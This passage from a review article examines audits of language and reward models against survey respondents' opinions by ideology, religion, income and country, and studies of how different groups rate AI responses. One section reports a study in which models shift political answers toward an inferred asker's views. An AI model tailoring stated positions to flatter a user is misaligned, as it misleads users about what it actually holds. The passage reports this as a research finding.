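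Concentration is large enough in principle to explain the gap, but it probably doesn't explain why the very conservative stand out. A likelier cause is that the models lean away from this group's views. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, the most recent OpenAI model they tested, typically put over 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, and that its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Fitting can shrink such predictions but can't reverse them. If the models with pronounced opinions lean liberal and the others have no strong pattern, a very conservative group is like the group in the earlier example that answered no when both models leaned towards yes or were neutral.

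This is a guess, but it is easy to test with the OpinionQA data by dividing each group's RMSE by its $s_g$. If the very conservative group still had the largest error, the models would be failing to reproduce the pattern of its opinions, and adding a conservative-leaning model should reduce the error. If its error were similar to that of the other groups, the original ranking would have come mostly from using RMSE without this scaling.

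Concentration looks like a better explanation for the highest income bracket in 2021. In that wave, college graduates expected more positive views of the US by 81 to 18, and people without a degree by 63 to 34. Graduates earn more on average, so high earners may also have been more united on foreign policy. However, one question split by education is weak evidence for a claim about income.

### Fitting individuals instead of groups

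Collina and colleagues had already run similar fits without groups in the single-user paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They drew 50 respondents at random from each survey wave and fitted each person's answers with combinations of the same nine models. The best non-negative combination consistently had a lower error than the best single model, and its error generally fell as the number of models grew.

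A single person's answers assign a utility of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to all the others, so the error is high even when a model's predictions match the group's answer shares exactly. If those shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), using them to predict a random member's answer gives an RMSE of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for a uniform guess. Nearly all of the error comes from disagreement among the members. The individual fits therefore show that combining models helps, but their error levels are weak evidence of how well the models capture the opinions of Republicans or Catholics, and they aren't comparable with the errors for groups.

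The other experiments in that paper gave larger improvements on more artificial data. In one, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios as an everyday person with common sense. The providers were 100 copies of the same model with reworded instructions. The best non-negative combination of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single copy, and an RMSE about 31 per cent lower. In the other, the target was the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the squared error fell by about 75 per cent, which halves the RMSE. Weighting the 100 copies equally did worse on the films than using the best single copy.

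Collina and colleagues repeated both experiments with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, and got similar results. But each experiment had only one target. An average rating over all film-goers can hide a group whose tastes differ from everyone else's, so a close fit to that average is no evidence about the fit for the worst group.

### Transfer factors when everyone gets the same system

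The fits so far concern personalised systems. When every user gets the same system, the guarantee requires the reverse fit, where a weighted sum of the groups' utilities matches each provider's utility. For each question, Collina and colleagues randomly drew one answer for every group, in proportion to how often the group's members gave it. They calculated each provider's utility from these answers and looked for the non-negative weights on the groups that best reproduced it. A group's transfer factor is one divided by its largest weight in any provider's fit, and this factor multiplies the error in the guarantee.

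With a single provider, the worst group's transfer factor depended heavily on the choice of model. For ideology, it was about 7 to 10 with the best model and over 10,000 with the worst. A factor of 10,000 means the group's weight is practically zero, so once the other groups are accounted for, the model is no more likely to predict an answer when more of this group's members give it. For religion, the factor was 20 to 30 even with the best model.

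A provider's utility is an average over the groups in the partition, so a model that matched every group perfectly would give each of the five ideological groups a weight of one fifth and a factor of 5. With 12 religious groups, the factor would be 12. The best single model's factor is 1.4 to 2 times this baseline for ideology and 1.7 to 2.5 times for religion. Much of the difference between the two partitions therefore comes from the number of groups, and only a little from religion being harder to cover.

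The guarantee still gets weaker. If the error were 0.02, the worst ideological group could lose between 0.28 and 0.40, and the worst religious group between 0.80 and 1.20, which would make the guarantee for religion nearly worthless.

Adding one or two more models lowered the worst group's factor by orders of magnitude. Most partitions needed two or three models before the factors levelled off, and religion needed four or five. The factors could not have risen, because a group's factor depends on its largest weight, and adding a model can't make that weight smaller. The speed of the drop is more informative, because it suggests that different models fit different groups poorly, so a few of them together cover every group.

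Only some providers have to meet the condition, so Collina and colleagues also tested every subset of the models. For ideology, a single well-chosen model was enough for a low factor, but a random one usually was not. With three models, even the average subset gave reasonable factors. The error of this reverse fit was 30 to 40 per cent larger than that of the fit for personalised systems, but this is only a rough comparison because the two fits have different targets.

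Collina and colleagues attribute the higher transfer factors of Mormon and Jewish respondents to these groups' heavy dependence on particular models. If the one provider that covers such a group leaves the market or retrains its model, the group's factor could rise sharply while other groups' factors stay the same, a risk that the group's current error doesn't reveal. Both groups are small, so some of this dependence may be noise. Pew Research Center puts the margin of error in the 2021 wave at 3.9 percentage points even for its 1,106 Republicans and Republican leaners.

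### Splitting people into more groups

Collina and colleagues varied the number of groups in a partition from two to five to see how finer groups affect the guarantee for a shared system. As the number of groups increased, the fitting error fell, which they attribute to the extra information that more groups provide. But the worst group's transfer factor rose faster than the error fell, so the guarantee became weaker overall.

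Simple averaging could produce much the same result. A provider's utility is an average over groups, and independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If the errors for different groups were independent, going from two groups to five would reduce the RMSE by about 37 per cent. The yardstick for the transfer factor would rise from 2 to 5, so the product of the two, which determines the guarantee, would increase by about 58 per cent even if the models covered every group equally well.

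The theorem is stricter than this because it uses the largest error over all combinations of answers. In the worst combination, every group gives the answer on which the fit is furthest off in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Without averaging, the bound would grow roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so a shared system's guarantee would be about two and a half times as loose for five groups as for two.

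## Audits of language models and reward models against survey respondents

An audit puts survey questions to a single model, rather than fitting a combination of models, and measures how far the model's answers are from each group's. This distance is the error of that one model, and it is an upper bound on the approximation error of any class containing the model when both are measured the same way.

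Santurkar and colleagues established the approach for these audits with OpinionQA in 2023. Researchers have since audited reward models and commercial chatbots, and have compared models with survey respondents outside the US.

### From survey answers to a score

Survey options often have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", but RMSE does not account for it. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" has the same RMSE as one that always answers "not at all", although the first is closer to the group.

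Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance. They number the options and calculate the least movement of probability, counted in steps along the scale, that would turn the model's distribution into the group's. Dividing by the longest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{W\bigl(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q)\bigr)}{N_q - 1} \right)$$

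Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, $N_q$ is the number of options, and *Q* is the set of questions. In the example, the model that is one step away scores 0.67 and the other scores 0. If a group's answers are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), matching them requires moving 0.10 of the probability by two steps, so the score is 0.90.

A model can score high without any information about a group's opinions. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between two options scores 0.80 against a group that splits 70 to 30. By comparison, scores for ideological groups in the 2023 audit ranged from 0.66 to 0.82.

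Audits measure a model's answers in different ways. Santurkar and colleagues used the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead asked models to state a percentage for each option, because next-word probabilities are often poorly calibrated and some models don't reveal them. Other researchers ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer. The choice of method may determine which income group the model appears to match worst.

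### Seven reward models and 60 groups

Elle audited seven open reward models against the 60 OpinionQA groups, using 493 questions with ordered answers. The score depended much more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback from chatbot users, the score against all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best.

The order of the groups was more stable. Elle ranked the groups by how well each model matched them and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs of models was 0.67. Within single partitions it varied:

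| Partition | Groups | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 0.91 |
| Party | 4 | 0.83 |
| Ideology | 5 | 0.69 |
| Religion | 12 | 0.67 |
| Religious attendance | 6 | 0.44 |

Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9 in a list of five and to 0.8 in a list of four. Two reward models therefore typically differed by roughly one such swap in how they ordered the income brackets. Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the seven aren't independent. On PRISM the models agreed less, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

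Elle argues that the order matters more than the level, because reward models that rank responses the same way train the same language model. But the correlations in the table compare rankings of groups, not of responses. Two reward models can both match Democrats better than Republicans and still prefer different responses to most prompts. The recurring order is evidence that the reward models lean toward the same groups, but it doesn't show that they would train the same language model.

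Elle also tried to remove the tilt by adding text to the prompt: a short biography of a group member, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about group membership, with its answer, before the main question. The effects were tiny, and most models matched a group better without the added text.

Prompting works better on chatbots than on reward models. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as someone from China, its score for Chinese respondents rose from 0.83 to 0.90. Asking in Chinese, without the instruction, raised it to 0.86. Chatbots may respond better to prompting because they are trained to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part, while reward models are trained only to rate responses. If so, a company that wants its reward model to fit a neglected group will have to change the training rather than the prompt.

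### Ten commercial models and 50,116 Europeans

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) audits ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral against 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The audit uses 47 survey questions about trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and personal values such as the importance of wealth or tradition.

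Wightman and colleagues put each question to each model 20 times, in English, and kept the most common answer. A respondent's score on a question is 1 minus the distance between her answer and the model's, as a fraction of the scale. They average these scores over the questions that every model answered, and then over the members of a group.

Overall scores ran from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Again, scores differed more between models than between groups, but part of the difference between models may come from hedging. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the middle answer is 1.2 steps from theirs on average, while an answer at either end is 2 steps away. A model can therefore raise its score by choosing the middle answer, and Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models tend to do so (their main text names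 Opus 4.7, their appendix Opus 4.6). When they resampled the models' answers, the gaps between groups stayed stable but the overall scores moved considerably, and they conclude that a specific score "does not carry much meaning".

Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, which was the largest gap across countries or within any social attribute. Wightman and colleagues then predicted individual scores from country alone, from 15 social attributes such as education and religion, and from both. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least on par with all 15 attributes combined. Country and the attributes together explained 28 to 43 per cent.

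More than half of the variation was therefore between people the survey puts in similar categories. A group's average is a weak predictor of how well a model matches an individual member.

Differences in social mix, such as the shares of rich and poor or religious and secular people, explain little of the spread in scores between countries. The spread barely changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted every country to the same mix. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation fell from 0.032 to 0.029. How much country explained depended on the questions. It explained much less for most models on the 21 questions about personal values, perhaps because opinions on gay adoption or the European Parliament follow national politics more closely than the wish for an exciting life does.

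Including interactions between the attributes improved the predictions only slightly. The disadvantages of belonging to several poorly matched groups seem to be mostly additive, and no large combination of groups seems to fare much worse than the sum of its separate disadvantages.

### Politics

Of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues audited, text-davinci-003 had the widest ideological gap. The untuned model davinci matched moderates best, with a score of 0.79, and the very liberal worst, at 0.77. The later text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, matched liberals best, at 0.72, and the very conservative worst, at 0.66, a gap two and a half times as wide. Training on human feedback didn't always widen the gap, since two other tuned OpenAI models, text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001, had slightly narrower gaps than davinci.

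The lean varied by subject. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on topics such as religion. The group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39 to 62 per cent of topics, averaged over attributes such as ideology and income. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes later research which similarly found that most models' answers favour particular policy positions, but found too little evidence that those answers follow one ideology across subjects.

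In Elle's reward models, by contrast, people who named "something else" as their party were among the best matched, and people with more extreme ideologies, on either side, tended to be matched less well.

Which party the models match worst also depends on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 500 Pew questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When it described the asker as a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lowest. Describing the asker as a university researcher had no comparable effect.

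An audit without such cues may therefore overstate the error for a Republican whose chatbot has information about her politics. It better reflects the error she would get from a system with no information about her. The reversal also doesn't show that the models fit Republicans well when given such cues, because a model could move to the Republican side of every question and still be far from the actual split of Republican answers.

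Counting the questions on which a model is closer to each group also hides the size of the gaps. If Democrats split 52 to 48 on a question and Republicans 48 to 52, every model will be closer to one party, but the difference hardly matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) similarly warns that comparing only the majority answers of two groups in OpinionQA can make them look further apart than their full distributions are.

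The European study grouped people by their interest in politics, but not by party or ideology. The models matched the least interested group less well. The survey included a question on left–right position, but Wightman and colleagues had to drop it because at least one model always refused to answer.

### Religion

The untuned models in the 2023 audit matched Protestants and Catholics best. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people without a religion, and among believers they matched Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus least well. Mormons and people who often attend religious services had low scores with all nine models.

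In Europe, more religious people generally had lower scores. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group in the study, 0.035 below the average. Protestants' score was 0.051 higher than Muslims', a gap of about a quarter of a step on a five-point question.

The gap is hard to attribute to religion itself for two reasons. First, 11 of the 47 questions concern gay rights or gender equality, on which models usually support equal rights or decline to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect some believers' traditional views on these topics, and a survey about charity or loneliness might have produced a smaller one. Second, religion overlaps with country. Many of Europe's Protestants live in Scandinavia, where scores were highest, and many of its Orthodox Christians, who also scored well below Protestants, live in the Balkans, where scores were among the lowest. The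 reported gaps between denominations don't separate the effect of religion from that of country.

A chatbot can also fail religious users by leaving religion out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, collected everyday questions that don't mention religion, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average reply was close to "maybe". The researchers then put the questions to 27 models, which mentioned religion in about 8 per cent of cases. Any mention counted, including a suggestion to pray or meditate.

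That figure doesn't represent everyday questions in general, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models fell furthest short of expectations. The more informative comparison covers all 343. It found a correlation of only 0.26 between people's expectations and the models' behaviour, so models were not reliably mentioning religion where people most expected it. It is less clear on which subjects models fall furthest short, because the results section lists grief among the subjects where models mention religion more often, while the discussion lists it among those where they mention it least.

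The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", not from a chatbot, and someone can expect a remark about God without wanting one. Still, more religious respondents expected more mention of religion, so an answer that omits it is further from their expectations than from secular respondents'. A multiple-choice audit can't detect this kind of error because its questions and answer options determine which topics come up.

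In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested how 20 models advise users who are considering changing religion. They told each model that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, covering every ordered pair of 14 religions and non-religious positions. GPT-5.4 rated each of the 3,640 responses from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of six people.

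On average, the models gave more encouragement to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than to leave them. For Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics, the reverse was true. The two religions in the question accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in ratings, the model for 15 per cent, and differences in how individual models treated individual religions for another 21 per cent. The average for Buddhism was even only because some models strongly favoured it and others did the opposite, so a Buddhist's experience would depend heavily on which chatbot she used.

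Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias. Some religions demand more of their members or rarely accept converts, and good advice would mention that. Their results do show that a close match in opinions doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. Non-religious people were among the better-matched groups in Europe, but in this test models gave more support to leaving atheism than to joining it.

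Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models on pairs of texts, one of which repeats a stereotype. Leading reward models tended to score the stereotyped text lower than the other when the stereotype was about race or religion, but higher when it was about gender or occupation. Models with better scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, also tended to be better at avoiding religious stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.52. However, the religious part of the test has only 78 pairs, and a reward model can avoid stereotypes about Muslims without predicting what Muslims prefer.

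### Who is worse matched, the rich or the poor?

The audits contradict each other on income. Elle found that people with family incomes under $30,000 were among the best matched of 60 groups, but Wightman and colleagues found that scores rose with income. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable, and people who had grown up with money troubles also had lower scores. The audits conflict in the same way on education. Elle's reward models were closest to less educated Southerners, while the commercial models were closest to people with doctorates.

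The 2023 audit contains both results:

| Models | How the audit read their answers | Best-matched people by income |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the nine language models tested by Santurkar and colleagues | Probabilities of the answer letters | Under $30,000 |
| The other two, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Probabilities of the answer letters | $100,000 or more |
| Elle's seven reward models | Scores converted to probabilities | Under $30,000 |
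| The ten commercial models of Wightman and colleagues | Most common of 20 answers | The better-off |

Santurkar and colleagues used the same respondents, questions and distance measure for all nine models. Differences between models can therefore reverse the order of the income groups, even without any difference between America and Europe.

They suggest that training on human feedback pulls a model towards the people who give the feedback. The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors behind InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. Elle's results don't fit this explanation well. Annotators' preferences enter the process through the reward model, so if annotators alone explained the pattern, reward models should favour educated and well-off people too, but these did the opposite. The argument isn't decisive, because the seven reward models learned from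 different annotators and at least one of them learned from AI feedback.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) points to another explanation. For most of the language models it tested, the score for a group was higher when the group's answers were spread more evenly over the options. Three large chat models were exceptions, at least before the paper adjusted for biases in how models pick options. Among the income, ideology and religion groups in Pew's surveys, the most evenly spread were low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues' untuned models matched these same groups best. A model that spreads its probability evenly, whatever the question, would produce the same ranking without reflecting anyone's views.

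Elle's reward models could show the same effect, because the probabilities computed from a model's scores depend on the scale of those scores, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that each reward model has its own scale. Suppose a low-income group chooses among four ordered options in proportions (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) and a high-income group in proportions (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). One reward model gives the options scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A second has the same preferences on a scale 30 times as large, with scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0.

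| Reward model | Probability of the first option | Alignment with low-income group | Alignment with high-income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scores | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Large scores | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Both models rank the options in the same order, with the high-income group's favourite first, yet the first model appears to fit the low-income group best and the second the high-income group. Elle's finding that people with extreme ideologies rank low is also what one would expect if many of the scores were close together. Nobody seems to have checked this, but it would be easy to add a hypothetical eighth reward model that gives every option the same score and see whether its ranking of the groups resembles those of the other seven.

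In their European study, Wightman and colleagues kept only each model's most common answer, which is like an extreme version of the second row. This discards the model's uncertainty, which the American studies keep. The distance measure is not the cause of the disagreement, because when a model always gives one answer, its Wasserstein distance from a group is the average distance between that answer and the members' answers, which is what the European study calculates.

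Discarding uncertainty doesn't automatically favour the rich. If the large-scale model had put its weight on the fourth option, the low-income group would have scored higher. The European result could therefore only arise if the models' answers were closer to those of better-off people, or if better-off people chose moderate answers, which are never far from any other answer. To test the second possibility, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always picks the middle of the scale. Some groups scored higher than others, but this pattern didn't explain the main findings.

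The choice of questions and countries could still contribute to the income gap. The European survey has many questions on climate change, equality and trust in other people, on which educated and well-off people may lean the same way as chatbots. How comfortable people feel on their income also depends on their country, since Bulgarians are poorer on average than Swedes. The reweighting described earlier shows that income and other attributes don't explain the gaps between countries, but it doesn't show how much of the income gap is due to country. Putting the European questions to Elle's reward models, or reducing those models' OpinionQA predictions to their top answer, could settle part of this.

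For now, the European study is the better evidence about chatbots in current use, because it tested recent ones and checked for the most obvious artefact. Elle's result is weak evidence that reward models favour the poor, because a flat prediction would also fit the highest income bracket worst, and that bracket was the hardest for the combinations of models in the 2021 survey. The evidence does not establish the poor as a clear worst group, since the income gaps in both language model audits are below 0.04.

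### Stated opinions and behaviour in use

People usually ask chatbots for help with tasks such as explaining a tax proposal or drafting a letter to a school, and rarely ask them to choose between "a somewhat good thing" and "a somewhat bad thing". Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers carries over to such tasks. They cite some early research that found the liberal lean of tuned models in other settings, but the conversion test shows that a model's advice can lean in a different direction from its opinions.

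Reward models are even further from their normal use in these audits. They are trained on full responses, where accuracy, tone and length all affect the score, but Elle gave them a survey question followed by a bare answer. The audits can't show whether a preference between two bare answers would disappear in practice when one response is better written, or would decide between two responses that are otherwise equally good.

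Refusals also limit what these audits can measure. The language models of 2023 declined to answer only 1 or 2 per cent of the time in this format. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 5 per cent. Wightman and colleagues left out the eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. Groups may well differ most on those topics, so the remaining questions could understate the gaps in opinion. In conversation, though, a chatbot that declines to take sides on abortion may suit both sides better than one that matches the average view.

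An audit is still useful as a warning. If a model's answers are consistently further from the views of Muslims than from those of Protestants, its developer has a reason to look at how the model handles Muslims' actual requests. But audit results go out of date quickly. Elle ran the reward models between March and November 2024. The European study included a version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, but companies have released newer models since. A ranking of groups that recurs across seven or ten models from one period may not hold for the next, just as the income ranking of OpenAI's early models reversed within a few releases.

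## Ratings of AI responses by people from different groups

Preference training relies on people's judgements of AI responses, which can differ from their opinions about the world. For example, two voters who disagree about immigration may both prefer the clearer explanation of how to apply for a visa, while people who agree on every policy may disagree about whether a chatbot should offer a worried parent sympathy or a list of steps. A group's preferences between responses could therefore be easy to predict even if its survey answers are hard to predict, or the reverse. A few research teams have collected ratings of responses together with the raters' social attributes.

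### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for much of this work with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations each, using prompts they wrote themselves: two on anything they liked, two on their values and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

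Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether it should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of models varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa, although rankings based on only 100 people were noisy. No model suited a majority, and Americans in the sample would pick the most popular model at most 45 per cent of the time when choosing between it and three others drawn at random.

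Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the model they chose tended to suit the US population slightly better than the one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it suited non-white Americans worse.

### Values in everyday requests

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether divisions found in opinion surveys reappear when people choose between AI responses. It used two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The scales draw on questions about topics like God, abortion and national pride, and they explain much of the variation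 between countries.

The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers. For most prompts, three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of one of these scales. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

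People within each country chose differently, but the five countries' results were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The similarity is the most direct evidence that groups with different opinions can differ less when they judge ordinary responses. However, the comparison was between countries, and the result may not hold for political parties or religious groups.

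The variation within countries is harder to interpret. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which accounted for 61 per cent of choices in the US and 35 per cent in India. A typical American saw about seven prompts per scale, which left fewer than three choices per scale. If people chose at random, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 because each score is based on so few choices. Scores would therefore vary widely even if nobody had consistent values.

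### The US–German study

The main source on differences by political leaning is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The participants were 1,095 people in the US and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person read five prompts, each with one response, and rated every response on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. The table lists the statistically significant group differences.

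| Quality | What raters judged | Difference in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups | Men 18% lower than women |
| Emotional awareness | Whether the response recognises the user's emotions | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black raters 44% higher than White raters |
| Sensitivity and openness | Whether it is thoughtful, encouraging and open | Conservatives 28% higher than liberals; Black raters 58% higher than White raters |
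| Helpfulness | Clarity, completeness and relevance | People aged 51–60 41% lower than those aged 18–30 |
| Stereotypical bias | Beliefs about people's abilities or interests based on gender | Men 21% lower than women |

These are differences in odds, so the differences in ratings are smaller than these percentages suggest. If 40 per cent of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 46 per cent of conservatives would. The paper's abstract gives the political difference in emotional awareness as 27.9 per cent, but the regression tables list 27.1 per cent for emotional awareness and 27.9 per cent for sensitivity.

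Ali and colleagues estimated 70 differences, of which three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Seven passed, and the two political differences among them had the weakest statistical support.

Every prompt concerned gender, and many came from collections written to provoke bad answers. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how toxic, helpful or stereotyped they found the responses overall, even though this material seems more likely than most to reveal political disagreement.

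The groups could still have preferred different responses, because the analysis estimates only one average difference per group for each quality. If conservatives found the Republican-voiced responses more helpful than liberals did, and the equality-minded ones less helpful, the two differences could cancel out. Groups can also differ in their average ratings but have the same preferences. A group that rates every response higher by the same small amount still ranks them in the same order as everyone else, and training on comparisons uses only the order. Separate results for each instruction would help to tell these cases apart.

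Members of the same group often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A person's politics is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a response.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

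Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. This gap is large relative to the effect of training on everyone's ratings, which raised the score by only 0.083. Models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters' ratings. For toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's, a small gap given that training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24.

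In all three comparisons, the model scored better when it was trained on ratings from the group that had rated the original responses less favourably. GPT-4o-mini gave the scores, and it agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of a small sample. If conservatives have a different idea of emotional awareness, a model trained on their ratings might suit them better and still score lower. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but it doesn't show how well each model serves each group, because Ali and colleagues didn't ask members of the groups to rate the trained models.

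They also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while using the majority rating for each response lowered it by only 0.158. Using only responses on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, but raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the responses, so this method must have left few training examples. Averaging the ratings also left just one label per response, but it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Having fewer labels is therefore unlikely to be the only reason majority voting did worse.

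### Do people who disagree on policy want different responses?

If people wanted very different things from a chatbot, a model tuned to each person should do much better than one tuned on everybody's ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 participants from the original PRISM study, about two years later. Each compared four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which.

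| Version | Share of first choices after one response |
|---|---|
| Tuned on PRISM ratings, with adjustments learned from the person's own | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the personally tuned version only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the one tuned on pooled ratings. Much of what they rewarded was common across people and groups. Each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. After the researchers accounted for length, specific content was the strongest predictor of a high rating among the traits they measured.

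So people who disagree about policy probably agree on much of what makes an ordinary response good. National differences in values faded on everyday prompts, and the average political differences were modest even on gender. But none of these studies compared the same people's policy opinions with their choices between responses, and none directly tested religious or income groups. The small benefit of personal tuning is an average, so some groups may benefit more. It may also have been small because the responses in PRISM were too similar to reveal what people disagreed about.

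### When all the candidates are alike

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues gave their 60 everyday prompts to 21 models and found that nearly all of them, when answering in English, leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. That figure probably overstates how much more people vary than models, because each model's score averages many more answers than a person's and so varies less by chance. The models' secular lean is better established, since people remained evenly balanced between traditional and secular-rational responses even when Zhang and colleagues counted choices of the default answer.

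Developers typically sample responses independently of one another. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt in this way, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional response, averaged across models. If religious users chose a traditional response whenever they could, secular users never did, and their tastes were otherwise identical, the two groups' choices would differ on only 15 per cent of the sets. A preference model trained on these choices would appear to fit both groups well.

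Making the sampling more random didn't reliably add variety in values. But when the researchers asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested what models could learn from independently sampled responses and from deliberately varied ones. They had GPT-4o pick the response to each PRISM prompt that was closest to a given value, then fine-tuned models on those choices. Models trained on independently sampled responses learned almost nothing about the value. Judging by the same value, GPT-4o preferred them to the original model only about half the time, even when the training candidates were PRISM's own responses from 21 models. It preferred the models trained on deliberately varied responses about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

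A narrow range of candidate responses can therefore hide disagreement, even when a rater's values are consistent. How much disagreement it hides among real people is less clear. A simulated rater who cares about only one value is an extreme case, and most Americans in the survey chose the default answer even when more traditional ones were available. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that the personal tuning in PRISM-X achieved little because the ratings contained little information about values.

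The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues released with their paper, should allow a better test. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening prompt, people chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default. The median participant had 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so the dataset also provides more data for learning each person's preferences.

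### How well models predict each group's choices

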